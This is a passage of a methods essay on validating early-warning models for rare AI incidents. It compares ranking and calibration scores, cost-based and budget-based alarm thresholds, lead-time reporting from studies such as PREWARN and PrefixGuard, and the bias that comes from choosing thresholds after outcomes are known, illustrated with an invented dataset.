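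The precision-recall curve instead plots precision against sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall. One common way to calculate the area under it is to multiply the precision at each threshold by the sensitivity gained there, then add the results. At thresholds of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01, the invented model's precision is 30%, 15% and 4%, and the gains in sensitivity are 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, so the area is about 0.18. Random guessing would give an area of about 0.02, the base rate, compared with an AUROC of 0.5.

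Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table, expected and observed incidents match almost perfectly because the example was built that way. Doubling every probability would leave AUROC and the precision-recall area unchanged, but the model would then predict 16 incidents instead of 8. A regulator who used that prediction to decide how many inspectors to hire would hire too many.

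Two further scores combine ranking and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for an incident and 0 for none. Lower is better, and the invented model scores 0.0169. Forecasting 2% for every developer-quarter would score 0.0196, and forecasting 0% would score 0.0200. All three scores look excellent because incidents are rare, so only the differences between them are informative.

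The logarithmic score averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. The invented model scores 0.068, which is 31% lower than the constant 2% forecast's 0.098. On the Brier score, the reduction is 14%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecast of zero followed by an incident makes it infinite. The two incidents given a probability of 0.01 account for a third of the invented model's total. This heavy penalty suits settings where false reassurance is dangerous, but it also means that one surprising incident can decide a comparison between two models.

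### AUROC or the precision-recall curve

Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The best-known argument for them is in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). A ROC curve divides the number of false alarms by the very large number of incident-free units, so a burdensome number of false alarms can look negligible. If incidents in the invented dataset became ten times rarer and the scores kept the same distributions, AUROC would still be 0.90. The area under the precision-recall curve would fall from 0.18 to about 0.02 because a much larger share of alarms would be false.

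McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the broader claim that the precision-recall area is therefore the better way to compare models. They show that the two areas differ in how they weight false alarms:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false alarm rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false alarm rate / alarm rate)

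Both averages are taken over thresholds set at the scores of the actual incidents, and the alarm rate is the share of all units with an alarm. Dividing by the alarm rate multiplies the false alarm rate by 40 when a model raises alarms for 2.5% of units, but only by 2 when it raises alarms for half of them. The precision-recall area therefore increases mainly when a model improves the top of its ranking.

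Suppose a model ranks 400 developer-quarters without ties, and eight of them had incidents. If the highest-ranked incident is in second place, moving it to first raises the precision-recall area by 0.06. Moving the lowest-ranked incident from 200th place to 199th raises it by 0.00003. Either move raises AUROC by 0.0003.

Choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve can also favour some developers over others. McDermott and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model and two groups with sufficiently different base rates, the ranking correction that most increases this area lies within the group with the higher base rate. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by this area improved the ranking within the first group and in one version worsened it within the second. Their results on four real datasets were weaker and mixed where the groups had similar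 base rates. A validator who chose between AI early-warning models this way could select one that ranks the quarters of a few incident-prone developers well and those of all other developers poorly.

"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends AUROC when nobody knows how a model will be used or when misses are especially harmful. It recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when false alarms do more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. The paper also identifies 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

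The two positions are compatible, because Saito and Rehmsmeier defend the precision-recall plot, while McDermott and colleagues criticise using the area under its curve to choose between models. For early-warning models, the preference for AUROC when misses are serious has a practical limit, because an inspectorate that can make eight visits a year gains nothing from a better ranking of the developers it will not visit. It should compare models by how many incidents they catch within those eight visits. The organisers of RARE25 warn that AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can both hide clinically important differences in precision, so neither can replace the figures at the chosen threshold.

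### A measure that does not depend on the base rate

It would be convenient to have one score that stays meaningful however rare incidents are. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes a family of "rare-event-stable" (RES) measures for this purpose. The main one is:

RES = sensitivity / (α × false alarm rate + 1 − α)

The user chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily false alarms count. With α at 0.5, the invented model scores 1.38. A perfect model would score 2, a rule that always raises an alarm would score 1, and a rule that never raises one would score 0.

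The formula does not include the base rate, so the central claim is correct when sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay fixed. The same is true of the likelihood ratio, the Peirce score and AUROC. Nikolopoulos accepts that Youden's J, another name for the Peirce score, also meets the technical condition for stability, but argues that it lacks an adjustable weight.

The main evidence is a simulation that lowers the base rate from one in a hundred to one in a million while keeping the score distributions fixed. In its harder setting, the threshold that maximises F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer. The average RES threshold was between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on α. This is good evidence that F1 is a poor way to choose a threshold when the base rate may change.

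The case against AUROC is weaker. Nikolopoulos reports values from 0.879 to 0.999 in that setting and concludes that AUROC loses its usefulness as events become rarer. But AUROC does not depend on the base rate if the score distributions are fixed, and the distributions used in the simulation imply a value of about 0.98 at every base rate. The spread is more likely due to chance, since each simulated sample contained only 20 or 100 positive cases.

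The second test uses real consumer loans. Nikolopoulos removed defaulters from the test data to lower the default rate from 6.6% to 0.1%, and recorded how far each measure's best threshold moved. Relative to their averages, the RES thresholds varied by 35% to 52%, compared with 34% for F1 and 26% for balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity). Nikolopoulos still recommends RES as stable and advises against F1 because its threshold drifts. The reason given is that RES thresholds moved within a narrower absolute range, at most 0.16 against 0.55 for F1, which should barely change the number of cases to review. But the size of that change depends on how many borrowers have scores within the range. In the invented dataset, lowering the threshold by 0.09, from 0.10 to 0.01, raises the number of alarms from 40 to 200.

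Anyone applying the method should also check it against the formulas. The abstract gives loan cut-offs of 4–9%, but the average cut-offs in the results are 1–4%. According to the text, a low α produces fewer alarms, but the formula and the results show that it produces more. The proof that F1 breaks down uses a version of F1 that leaves out misses, although the simulation defines F1 correctly.

A more serious problem is that the score can reverse the correct ranking when the weight reflects the actual loss from each kind of error. Suppose a missed incident is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The paper's conversion rule then sets α at 0.1, which gives the invented model a score of 0.83 and the always-alarm rule a score of 1.00. But if we add up the losses directly, counting each false alarm as one unit, the model does better. Its 34 false alarms and two misses total 34 + 2 × 9 = 52 units,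 while the always-alarm rule's 392 false alarms total 392.

RES gives this result because it implicitly puts more weight on each miss as incidents become rarer. Nikolopoulos defends this for fields such as financial supervision, where a rare failure can do disproportionate damage. The weighting makes sense when rarer events are also more severe, but less so when the same kind of breach becomes rarer because developers have improved their security, since each breach does no more damage than before.

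With α at 0.5, the invented model has the same RES score, 1.38, at base rates of 2% and 0.2%. An inspector makes about six wasted visits for each correct alarm at the 2% rate and about 58 at the 0.2% rate, so a user who sees only the RES score cannot tell these situations apart.

### What to report

Medical researchers have given thorough advice on choosing measures for models that support decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of practical value such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. The last is easy for AI incidents, because with eight incidents a validator can list every score.

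They single out F1 because it neither rewards correct probabilities nor accounts for how serious different errors are. In the invented dataset, F1 is 0.25 at a threshold of 0.10 and 0.33 at 0.30, so someone maximising F1 would choose the higher threshold and miss five of the eight incidents, regardless of how serious a miss is.

Evaluators also need to read individual cases to supplement the statistics. Noren and colleagues work in drug safety, where computers search large collections of reports for rare items such as duplicates or exposures during pregnancy. They recommend examining individual cases in a structured way and warn against test sets without difficult positives. In the invented dataset, the six correct alarms might all concern developers that had had an incident the year before. A rule that raises an alarm after any recent incident could then do as well as the model, and only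 the two misses would test whether the model can predict an incident at a developer without a recent one.

Reading the cases also shows how much each error matters, which an error count cannot. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* evaluated software that removes names from drug-safety reports. A close review found that the rare names it missed tended not to compromise patients' confidentiality. People validating an early-warning model can similarly check whether a false alarm came just before a near miss, but the alarm should still count as false if the protocol defines it that way.

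A validation report for an early-warning model should contain at least the following items, with a confidence interval for each proportion because there are so few incidents.

| Item | Invented data | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts, the number of developers and the period | 6, 34, 2 and 358; 20 developers; 5 years | Readers can calculate any other threshold-dependent measure |
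| Sensitivity, as a fraction | 6/8 | It shows how many incidents the model missed and how few the result rests on |
| Precision, next to the base rate | 15% at 2% | It shows what an alarm is worth, and in what setting |
| False alarms per year | 6.8 | The inspectorate can compare it with its staff |
| AUROC, with the score of every incident | 0.90 | It measures ranking without depending on the threshold or the base rate |
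| Expected and observed incidents, by score | 8.0 and 8 in total | It reveals probabilities that are too high or too low, which AUROC cannot |
| Net benefit | Depends on the costs chosen | It weighs false alarms against correct ones |
| Results for never-alarm, always-alarm and recent-incident rules | Sensitivity of 0% and 100% for the first two | They show whether the model improves on rules that need no model |

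Accuracy, F1 and RES can be left out, because anyone who wants them can calculate them from the four counts.

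## Setting the alarm threshold before the test

The invented model raises an alarm at a score of 0.10 or higher, but nothing so far justifies that number. A threshold set before the outcomes are known can legitimately be based on either the consequences of right and wrong alarms or the number of alarms that somebody can follow up.

### The threshold that the costs imply

Suppose every alarm sends an inspector to the developer. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the wasted visit and the disruption it causes. Let B be the net benefit of a correct alarm, meaning the harm that an average visit prevents minus the cost of the visit. If the probability of an incident is p, an alarm is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when

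p > C / (C + B)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. In the invented example, suppose a visit costs 1 unit, a breach does 50 units of damage, and a visit prevents half of the breaches it precedes. B is then 25 − 1 = 24 units and C is 1 unit, so the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. At that threshold, the regulator would accept up to 24 wasted visits for each one that precedes a breach.

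B has to account for the chance that the response fails. *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence* puts the cost of a missed MRI scan at about £150 and of a telephone reminder at £6. If every call worked, B would be £144, or 24 times C, and the hospital should call any patient with more than a 4% chance of not turning up. But reminders prevent only about a third of missed appointments, so B is about £43.50 and the threshold rises to 12%. Nobody has measured how often an inspection prevents an AI incident, so this part of B is a guess.

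The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated. No developer-quarter in the invented dataset scores between 0.01 and 0.10, so a threshold of 0.04 produces the same 40 alarms as before. If the 160 developer-quarters that score 0.01 had scored 0.05 instead, the same rule would raise 200 alarms.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure of a model's value that uses the same costs. Net benefit counts correct alarms, subtracts false alarms weighted by their relative cost, and divides by the number of units:

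net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms × C/B) / units

C/B equals the odds at the threshold, which are 4 to 96, or 1/24, when the threshold is 4%. For the 400 invented developer-quarters:

- The model scores (6 − 34/24) / 400 = 0.0115.
- Never raising an alarm scores 0.
- Always raising an alarm scores (8 − 392/24) / 400 = −0.021.

A perfect model would catch all eight incidents without a false alarm and score 0.02, the base rate. The invented model therefore achieves 57% of the possible gain. Multiplying its score by 400 gives 4.6, so over five years its alarms are worth as much as catching 4.6 incidents with no false alarms.

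Net benefit is positive only when precision exceeds the threshold probability or, equivalently, when the ratio of correct to false alarms exceeds C/B. The 40 alarms have a precision of 15%, so they do more good than harm at a threshold of 4%. If each correct alarm were worth only four false ones, the threshold would be 20% and the same 40 alarms would have a net benefit of −0.006. A regulator with that threshold should act only on the ten developer-quarters that score 0.30.

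### Usefulness in financial-crisis warning

Economists who try to predict financial crises use a similar measure. Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken introduced it in *Quasi Real Time Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (2011) and called it usefulness. A policymaker chooses a weight θ, between 0 and 1, for missed crises and gives the remaining weight to false alarms:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

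usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss

A rule that never raises an alarm has a loss of θ, and one that always raises an alarm has a loss of 1 − θ. A model's usefulness is how much lower its loss is than that of the better of these two rules. With equal weights, the invented model's usefulness is 0.33, half its Peirce score.

When crises are rare, giving the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm. In the invented dataset, one more miss raises the miss rate by 1/8, while one more false alarm raises the false alarm rate by only 1/392, so equal weights treat a miss as 49 times as bad. Peter Sarlin corrected this in *On Policymakers' Loss Functions and the Evaluation of Early Warning Systems* (2013) by multiplying the miss rate by the frequency of crises and the false alarm rate by the frequency of calm periods, so that the weights apply to individual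 errors. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, his version also gives the invented model 57% of the possible gain. It matches net benefit as long as never raising an alarm is better than always raising one.

### When nobody can price the harm

A regulator can say how many fruitless visits it would accept for one that finds a developer heading for a breach, even if it can't value the breach in dollars. Doctors have a milder form of the same valuation problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* explains that the formula needs only an exchange rate between false and true alarms, such as the regulator's number of visits. In medicine, researchers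 can get this rate by asking about common practice.

People will choose different thresholds, so the validator should report results over a range of them. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. The next table gives six points from the invented model's curve.

| Value of a correct alarm, in false alarms (B/C) | Threshold | Alarms raised | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of always raising an alarm |
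|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 400 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 200 | 0.0176 | 0.0151 |
| 49 | 2% | 40 | 0.0133 | 0 |
| 24 | 4% | 40 | 0.0115 | −0.021 |
| 9 | 10% | 40 | 0.0056 | −0.089 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 | 0.0031 | −0.225 |

Interested parties should agree on the range of thresholds before the test, since otherwise the model's developer could show only the part of the curve where the model does well. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* provides an example of a reasoned choice. Bleeding occurs after 0.8% to 3.5% of tonsillectomies, and the researchers calculated net benefit at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% because they wanted thresholds above the usual bleeding rate but below the level at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene. This kind of range would be too narrow for AI incidents, because someone who considers a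 breach catastrophic may want to act at probabilities below the base rate, where inspecting everyone is better than inspecting nobody.

In the top row of the table, the price is extremely high. Once a correct alarm is worth at least 499 false ones, the threshold falls to 0.2%, the lowest score the invented model gives. Following the rule then means visiting all 20 developers every quarter, so the model adds nothing. Calling the harm priceless therefore doesn't help anyone decide which developer to visit first, and in practice the number of inspectors would determine how many visits take place.

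The threshold also depends on the response an alarm triggers. Asking a developer for documents is much less disruptive than delaying a release, so the same regulator could reasonably ask for documents at a probability of 1% and consider a delay only at 30%. Each response needs its own threshold and its own row in the results.

### Alarm budgets

An alarm budget sets the threshold from the number of alarms that people can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which proposes a warning system for intensive care, recommends agreeing on this number with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for 120 daily scores. An alarm on 5% of these would mean six alarms a day, or about 2,190 a year. A team willing to accept two a day would need an alarm rate of no more than 1.7%.

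In the invented example, the inspectorate's eight visits a year add up to 40 in five years, or 10% of the 400 developer-quarters, so a threshold of 0.10 uses up the budget exactly. But two alarms per quarter is only an average, and six developers might cross the threshold in the same quarter. The protocol should state in advance which of them the inspectors would visit, for example those with the highest scores, and how they would break ties. A developer they would have skipped should count as having had no alarm.

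An alarm budget controls the workload but does not guarantee any level of benefit. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive care. With alarms for 10% of patients, the model identified 52% of the deaths in one dataset, and 55% of its alarms were correct. With the same budget in a second dataset, it identified only 34% of the deaths, and 32% of its alarms were correct.

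Inspection capacity and the relative value of correct and false alarms can also imply different thresholds. If the inspectorate could make only two visits a year, it would have to restrict itself to the ten developer-quarters that score 0.30. If one correct alarm is worth 24 false ones, the remaining 30 visits would have caught three more incidents and wasted 27 trips, for a net gain of 3 × 24 − 27 = 45 units, which is a reason to hire more inspectors. With 200 visits available, the inspectorate could visit every developer-quarter that scores 0.01 or higher. It would catch all eight incidents but waste 192 visits, and since 8 × 24 = 192, the net benefit would be zero. The sensible rule is to calculate both thresholds and use the higher one.

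### A budget in use: PREWARN

De Negri and colleagues introduced PREWARN, an evaluation method that applies a budget to failures inside a single response from a language model. They tested it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. An early alarm would let an operator stop or steer the response before the loop begins.

The researchers collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Another language model marked where each loop started, and human reviewers then checked every response in the test data that had reached the length limit. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops. They moved the starting point in 8% to 26% of the confirmed cases, depending on the model.

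The method first sets the threshold on separate validation data, at the lowest value that keeps alarms on healthy responses within a limit such as 5%. It then applies that fixed threshold to the test data and compares the first alarm in each failed response with the start of the loop. An alarm that comes after the loop has started counts as a detection, not a warning.

Most of the monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it writes. The researchers compared them with random alarms and with rules that need no training, such as one that measures how much of the recent text repeats itself. They calculated the share of early alarms only among failures that had an alarm at all. Multiplying it by the share of failures with an alarm gives the sensitivity that matters to a user, the share of all loops with an alarm before they began:

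| Monitor and false-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms, 5% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Repetition rule, 5% | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| Basic probe, 1% | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| Basic probe, 5% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Basic probe, 10% | 75% | 72% | 38% |

Whether the probe looks like an early-warning system depends largely on the budget. On Llama, it warns before most loops with a 5% budget, but before fewer than one in five with a 1% budget.

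The table also shows that, over all loops, the repetition rule gives an early warning about three times as often as random alarms do, with roughly the same share of false alarms. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained rule warns much more often than random alarms. That is true among failures that had an alarm, but it leaves out the roughly two-thirds of failures that random alarms miss.

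AUROC did not reflect any of these differences in timing. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches its length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models, although it can never give advance warning. In another test, the researchers changed the scores of a probe within each response but kept the highest score. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.9998 because it was calculated from the highest score alone. At a 1% budget, the original probe's first alarm came before the loop in 24% of cases, compared with 96% when the scores were shuffled at random and 1% when only the highest score was kept. Neither altered version could work as a real monitor, because both use scores from later in the response.

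The metric used on validation data affects which monitor a developer would choose. The researchers ranked 27 versions of the probe on validation data, then compared that ranking with one based on how much of the text just before a loop each version flagged in the test. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking by AUROC gave a tau of 0.33, while ranking by the amount of pre-loop text flagged on validation data gave 0.94.

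The false-alarm rate stayed close to the budget on new responses of the same kind, with the probes raising alarms on 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy responses. It fell below 1% on programming and medical prompts, which the researchers had kept out of training, but the basic probe's early warnings on Llama also fell, from 59% of loops to 20%. The old threshold was stricter than intended for these prompts, so recalibrating it on similar prompts might have recovered some of the lost warnings.

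### Lead time and false alarms

A rule that raises an alarm for every developer on the first day of every quarter gives the longest possible lead time. Lead time is therefore informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, and evaluators should compare two models at the same rate.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared monitors for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. Their PrefixGuard monitor estimates after each step whether the run will fail. They used earlier successful runs to set each monitor's threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. A simple method for spotting unusual logs caught every failed run in three of the four test collections, but its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left. PrefixGuard's alarms came with an average of 15% to 39% of the run left across its different versions, depending on the collection.

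Training PrefixGuard to warn earlier can also make it miss more failures. In one collection, a version trained to predict failure within three steps caught 96% of failed runs, with an average of 22% of the run left. A version trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, with 62% left. Both had false-alarm rates close to 10%. However, Huang and colleagues measured lead time from the end of the run. The agent may have made its decisive mistake well before the alarm, which is why PREWARN requires the start of the failure.

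Comparing models' lead times is much less informative when their false-alarm rates aren't held equal. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures of GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, in a ByteDance cluster. For one type of memory fault, a rival method, ChatTime, gave a median warning of 27.5 hours, against 22 hours for their own system, Falcon. But only 18% of ChatTime's alarms were correct, compared with 61% of Falcon's, and it caught fewer of the failures. ChatTime's median was also calculated only from the failures it caught.

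For another memory fault, the choice of model depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional failure caught. ChatTime caught every failure but raised 121 false alarms. The published percentages imply that there were only six failures, of which Falcon caught two with one false alarm. ChatTime therefore caught four more failures but raised 120 more false alarms, or 30 for each additional failure. It has the higher net benefit only if catching a failure is worth more than 30 false alarms. Sun and colleagues preferred Falcon because of its higher F1, which cannot take that value into account.

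When ByteDance deployed Falcon, every alarm meant moving work to other machines and running diagnostic tests, so the researchers set the threshold to maximise precision while keeping a minimum sensitivity. In one month, on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, the system raised 50 alarms, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. The total number of failures is confidential. Net benefit doesn't require it, because the formula uses only correct and false alarms, but outsiders can't tell how many failures the system missed. They would have the same problem if an AI developer published only its model's correct and false alarms.

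### What carries over to AI developers

The way PREWARN and PrefixGuard set a threshold applies to serious incidents better than their results do. Both methods calibrate the false-alarm budget on healthy cases alone, which are plentiful even in a dataset with very few incidents. PrefixGuard's rule needs at least 9 healthy cases for a 10% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. If a validator used the first three years of the invented dataset for calibration and the last two for testing, the calibration data would contain about 235 incident-free developer-quarters.

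These developer-quarters are less informative than the same number of separate agent runs, because they come from only 20 developers, whose risk probably changes slowly from quarter to quarter. PrefixGuard's budget also holds only on average, and only if future healthy cases resemble the earlier ones. On a set of customer-service tasks, the false-alarm rate was 11% to 13% instead of the budgeted 10%, even though the test runs came from the same source as the calibration runs. AI developers change their models and safeguards every few months, so a larger error would be unsurprising. Undisclosed incidents would also make the threshold too high, because the rule would count their high scores as false alarms.

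Measuring how many incidents a model catches is much harder, because it requires failures to test on. PREWARN's test data contained between 116 and 315 loops for each language model, and between a third and three-quarters of the runs in PrefixGuard's collections failed. The GPU study is closer to the case of AI incidents, since its published percentages imply between 6 and 26 failures of each type in the test. In the invented dataset, the last two years would contain about three incidents, so a validator could hold the false-alarm rate near its budget and still know almost nothing about the model's sensitivity.

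The first three years contain only about five incidents, which is also too few to choose between 27 versions of a model, as De Negri and colleagues did. The validator would do better to settle on one model and set its threshold from the costs or the budget, since neither method requires any past incidents.

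## What goes wrong when the threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known

Many researchers use past incidents to choose the threshold. They try every value on the recorded outcomes, keep the one that best separates incidents from quiet periods, and then report how well the model did at that threshold on the same outcomes. On average, the reported performance is too high, and the error is larger when the data contain fewer incidents.

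### How a search turns luck into performance

The number of words in a developer's latest press release cannot predict incidents. But suppose that, by chance, five of the eight incidents in the invented dataset followed a press release of more than 900 words, while only 40% of the incident-free developer-quarters did. An alarm that goes off above 900 words would then have a sensitivity of 62.5%, a false alarm rate of 40% and a Peirce score (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.225. On future data, its Peirce score would be zero on average.

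Someone who tries every possible word count will nearly always find one at which the incidents look special, even though a cutoff of 900 words chosen beforehand would rarely give this result by luck.

Useful scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. The best threshold for a useful score depends partly on a real difference between incidents and quiet quarters and partly on chance features of these eight incidents, and a single dataset isn't enough to separate the two.

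### The size of the error for a worthless score

If we rank the 400 developer-quarters from the longest press release to the shortest and lower the threshold one step at a time, sensitivity rises by 1/8 whenever the threshold passes an incident, and the false alarm rate rises by 1/392 whenever it passes a quiet quarter. If the score is worthless, the incidents are scattered through the ranking at random, so the Peirce score wanders around zero and returns to zero at the lowest threshold, where every developer-quarter has an alarm. Choosing the best threshold after the outcomes are known means reporting the highest point of this random walk.

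Statisticians call that highest point the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For large samples, they have a simple approximation for the chance that it exceeds a value d:

P(best Peirce score > d) ≈ exp(−2Nd²)

N = incidents × quiet quarters / all quarters

In the invented dataset, N is 8 × 392 / 400 = 7.84. Setting the probability to 1 in 20 and solving for d gives √(ln 20 / 2N), or 0.44. Adding up the probabilities over all values of d gives the mean, √(π / 8N), or 0.22.

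Researchers usually try more than one indicator. If they test 20 independent, worthless indicators and keep the best, its median score is 0.46. A single worthless indicator exceeds that score only 3.4% of the time, but the chance that none of the 20 exceeds it is 0.966^20, or about one half. An indicator with this score could catch seven of the eight incidents with a false alarm rate of 41%, which would look promising.

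| Incidents, at a 2% base rate | Mean best Peirce score | Value exceeded 1 time in 20 | Median for the best of 20 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

These figures are approximate, and for eight incidents exact calculation gives values about 0.02 lower. Collecting more quarters without incidents barely helps, because N cannot exceed the number of incidents. With eight incidents in 4,000 developer-quarters instead of 400, the mean would still be 0.22.

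The invented early-warning model has a Peirce score of 0.66, and its threshold of 0.10 happens to be the best of the four available. By an exact count, a single worthless model would reach 0.66 at its best threshold about 0.03% of the time, and the best of 20 worthless models would do so about 0.7% of the time. So even if somebody had chosen the threshold after seeing the outcomes, the model would probably not be worthless, but its true Peirce score would probably be below 0.66.

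### What medical researchers found

Doctors have long used cut-offs to turn a continuous measurement into a yes or no, and medical statisticians have measured the bias from choosing those cut-offs after the outcomes are known. *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) examined cancer researchers' habit of trying many cut-offs for a biological marker and reporting the one with the smallest p-value. When the marker had no relation to survival, this procedure produced a "significant" result about 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

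Ewald (2006), in *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research*, simulated studies of 100 people, half of them ill. In 6 of 20 such studies, choosing the cut-off after the outcomes were known inflated sensitivity or specificity by five percentage points. Ewald recommended fixing cut-offs in advance for studies with fewer than 50 cases of disease. AI incidents are unlikely to reach that number soon under any strict definition.

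In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues varied the sample size, the prevalence and the shape of the score distributions. For a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% for each in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the distributions made little difference.

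These simulations used artificial scores, but Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression. When they treated this pool as the whole population, the best cut-off was 8 points, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and selected the best cut-off for each sample separately.

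| People per sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points |

Each sample of 100 contained about ten people with depression, close to the eight incidents in the invented dataset. Choosing the cut-off from the sample gave the correct value of 8 in only 17% of these samples. When the researchers instead applied a cut-off of 8 to every sample, the average error in sensitivity was at most 0.8 points at any sample size.

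Sensitivity was inflated much more than specificity because each sample had far fewer people with depression than without. AI incident data are even more imbalanced, so a validator should expect nearly all of the inflation to appear in the share of incidents caught, which is also the figure readers notice most.

The total inflation in the smallest samples, about 7 points, is well below the 21 points that the formula above predicts for a worthless score with ten cases among 100 people. Because the questionnaire works, fewer cut-offs perform close to the best one, so chance is less likely to make the wrong one look best. Models with the least real skill therefore gain the most when the threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known, and comparing each model at its own best threshold favors the weakest models.

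Choosing a cut-off after the outcomes are known also produces false findings about subgroups. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. Of those studies, 40% recommended their own cut-off for the kind of patient they had examined. But cut-offs vary just as widely by chance among samples from a single population. Concluding from two or three incidents that developers of open-weight models need a lower alarm threshold would be the same mistake.

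### Indicators of currency crises

In the 1990s economists fitted thresholds to past financial crises, and the Asian crisis of 1997 then tested those thresholds. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) studied 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995, using 15 monthly indicators that included exports, foreign reserves and the real exchange rate. An indicator gave a signal when it crossed its threshold, and the signal counted as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months.

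They set each threshold as a percentile of a country's own history, and chose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio over the recorded crises:

noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / sensitivity

This ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, and minimising it favours strict thresholds that rarely give a signal. On the invented AI data, the ratio is 0.12 at a threshold of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.30, so minimising it would set the threshold at 0.30 and miss five of the eight incidents.

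In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how useful three models proposed before the Asian crisis would have been in late 1996. They estimated each model on earlier data and compared its forecasts with the crises of 1997. Two models gave no useful forecasts. The indicators of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart did better, and Berg and Pattillo judged those forecasts somewhat informative but not reliable.

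The fitted thresholds probably explain only a small part of this disappointment. With 76 independent crises, a worthless indicator's best Peirce score would average about 0.07, a third of the value for eight incidents. Selecting the indicators may have added to the error. Crises also cluster in particular countries and years, so the record held less evidence than 76 separate events would, and the Asian crisis may have differed in kind from earlier ones. Berg and Pattillo's test does not separate these causes, but it shows why a fixed method is valuable, since nobody could have adjusted those models to fit the events of 1997.

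Berg and Pattillo also found that plausible changes to the indicator model improved its forecasts. They made those changes after the Asian crisis, so only a later crisis could show whether the improvement was real.

### Other choices made too late

Choosing the warning window or the definition of "serious" after the outcomes are known can also inflate a model's measured performance. Suppose the owner of the invented model looks at its two misses. One incident came three weeks into a quarter, and the model had raised an alarm for that developer in the quarter before. Lengthening the warning window to six months turns this miss into a success and also removes a false alarm. The other missed incident was a break-in that exposed no personal data, unlike the six incidents the model flagged. Restricting "serious" to incidents that exposed personal data excludes it. Sensitivity has now risen from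 6/8 to 7/7, although none of the model's scores has changed.

A reasonable person could defend a six-month window or a stricter definition. The bias arises because the owner looked only for changes that would fix an error, not for equally reasonable ones that would turn a success into a miss.

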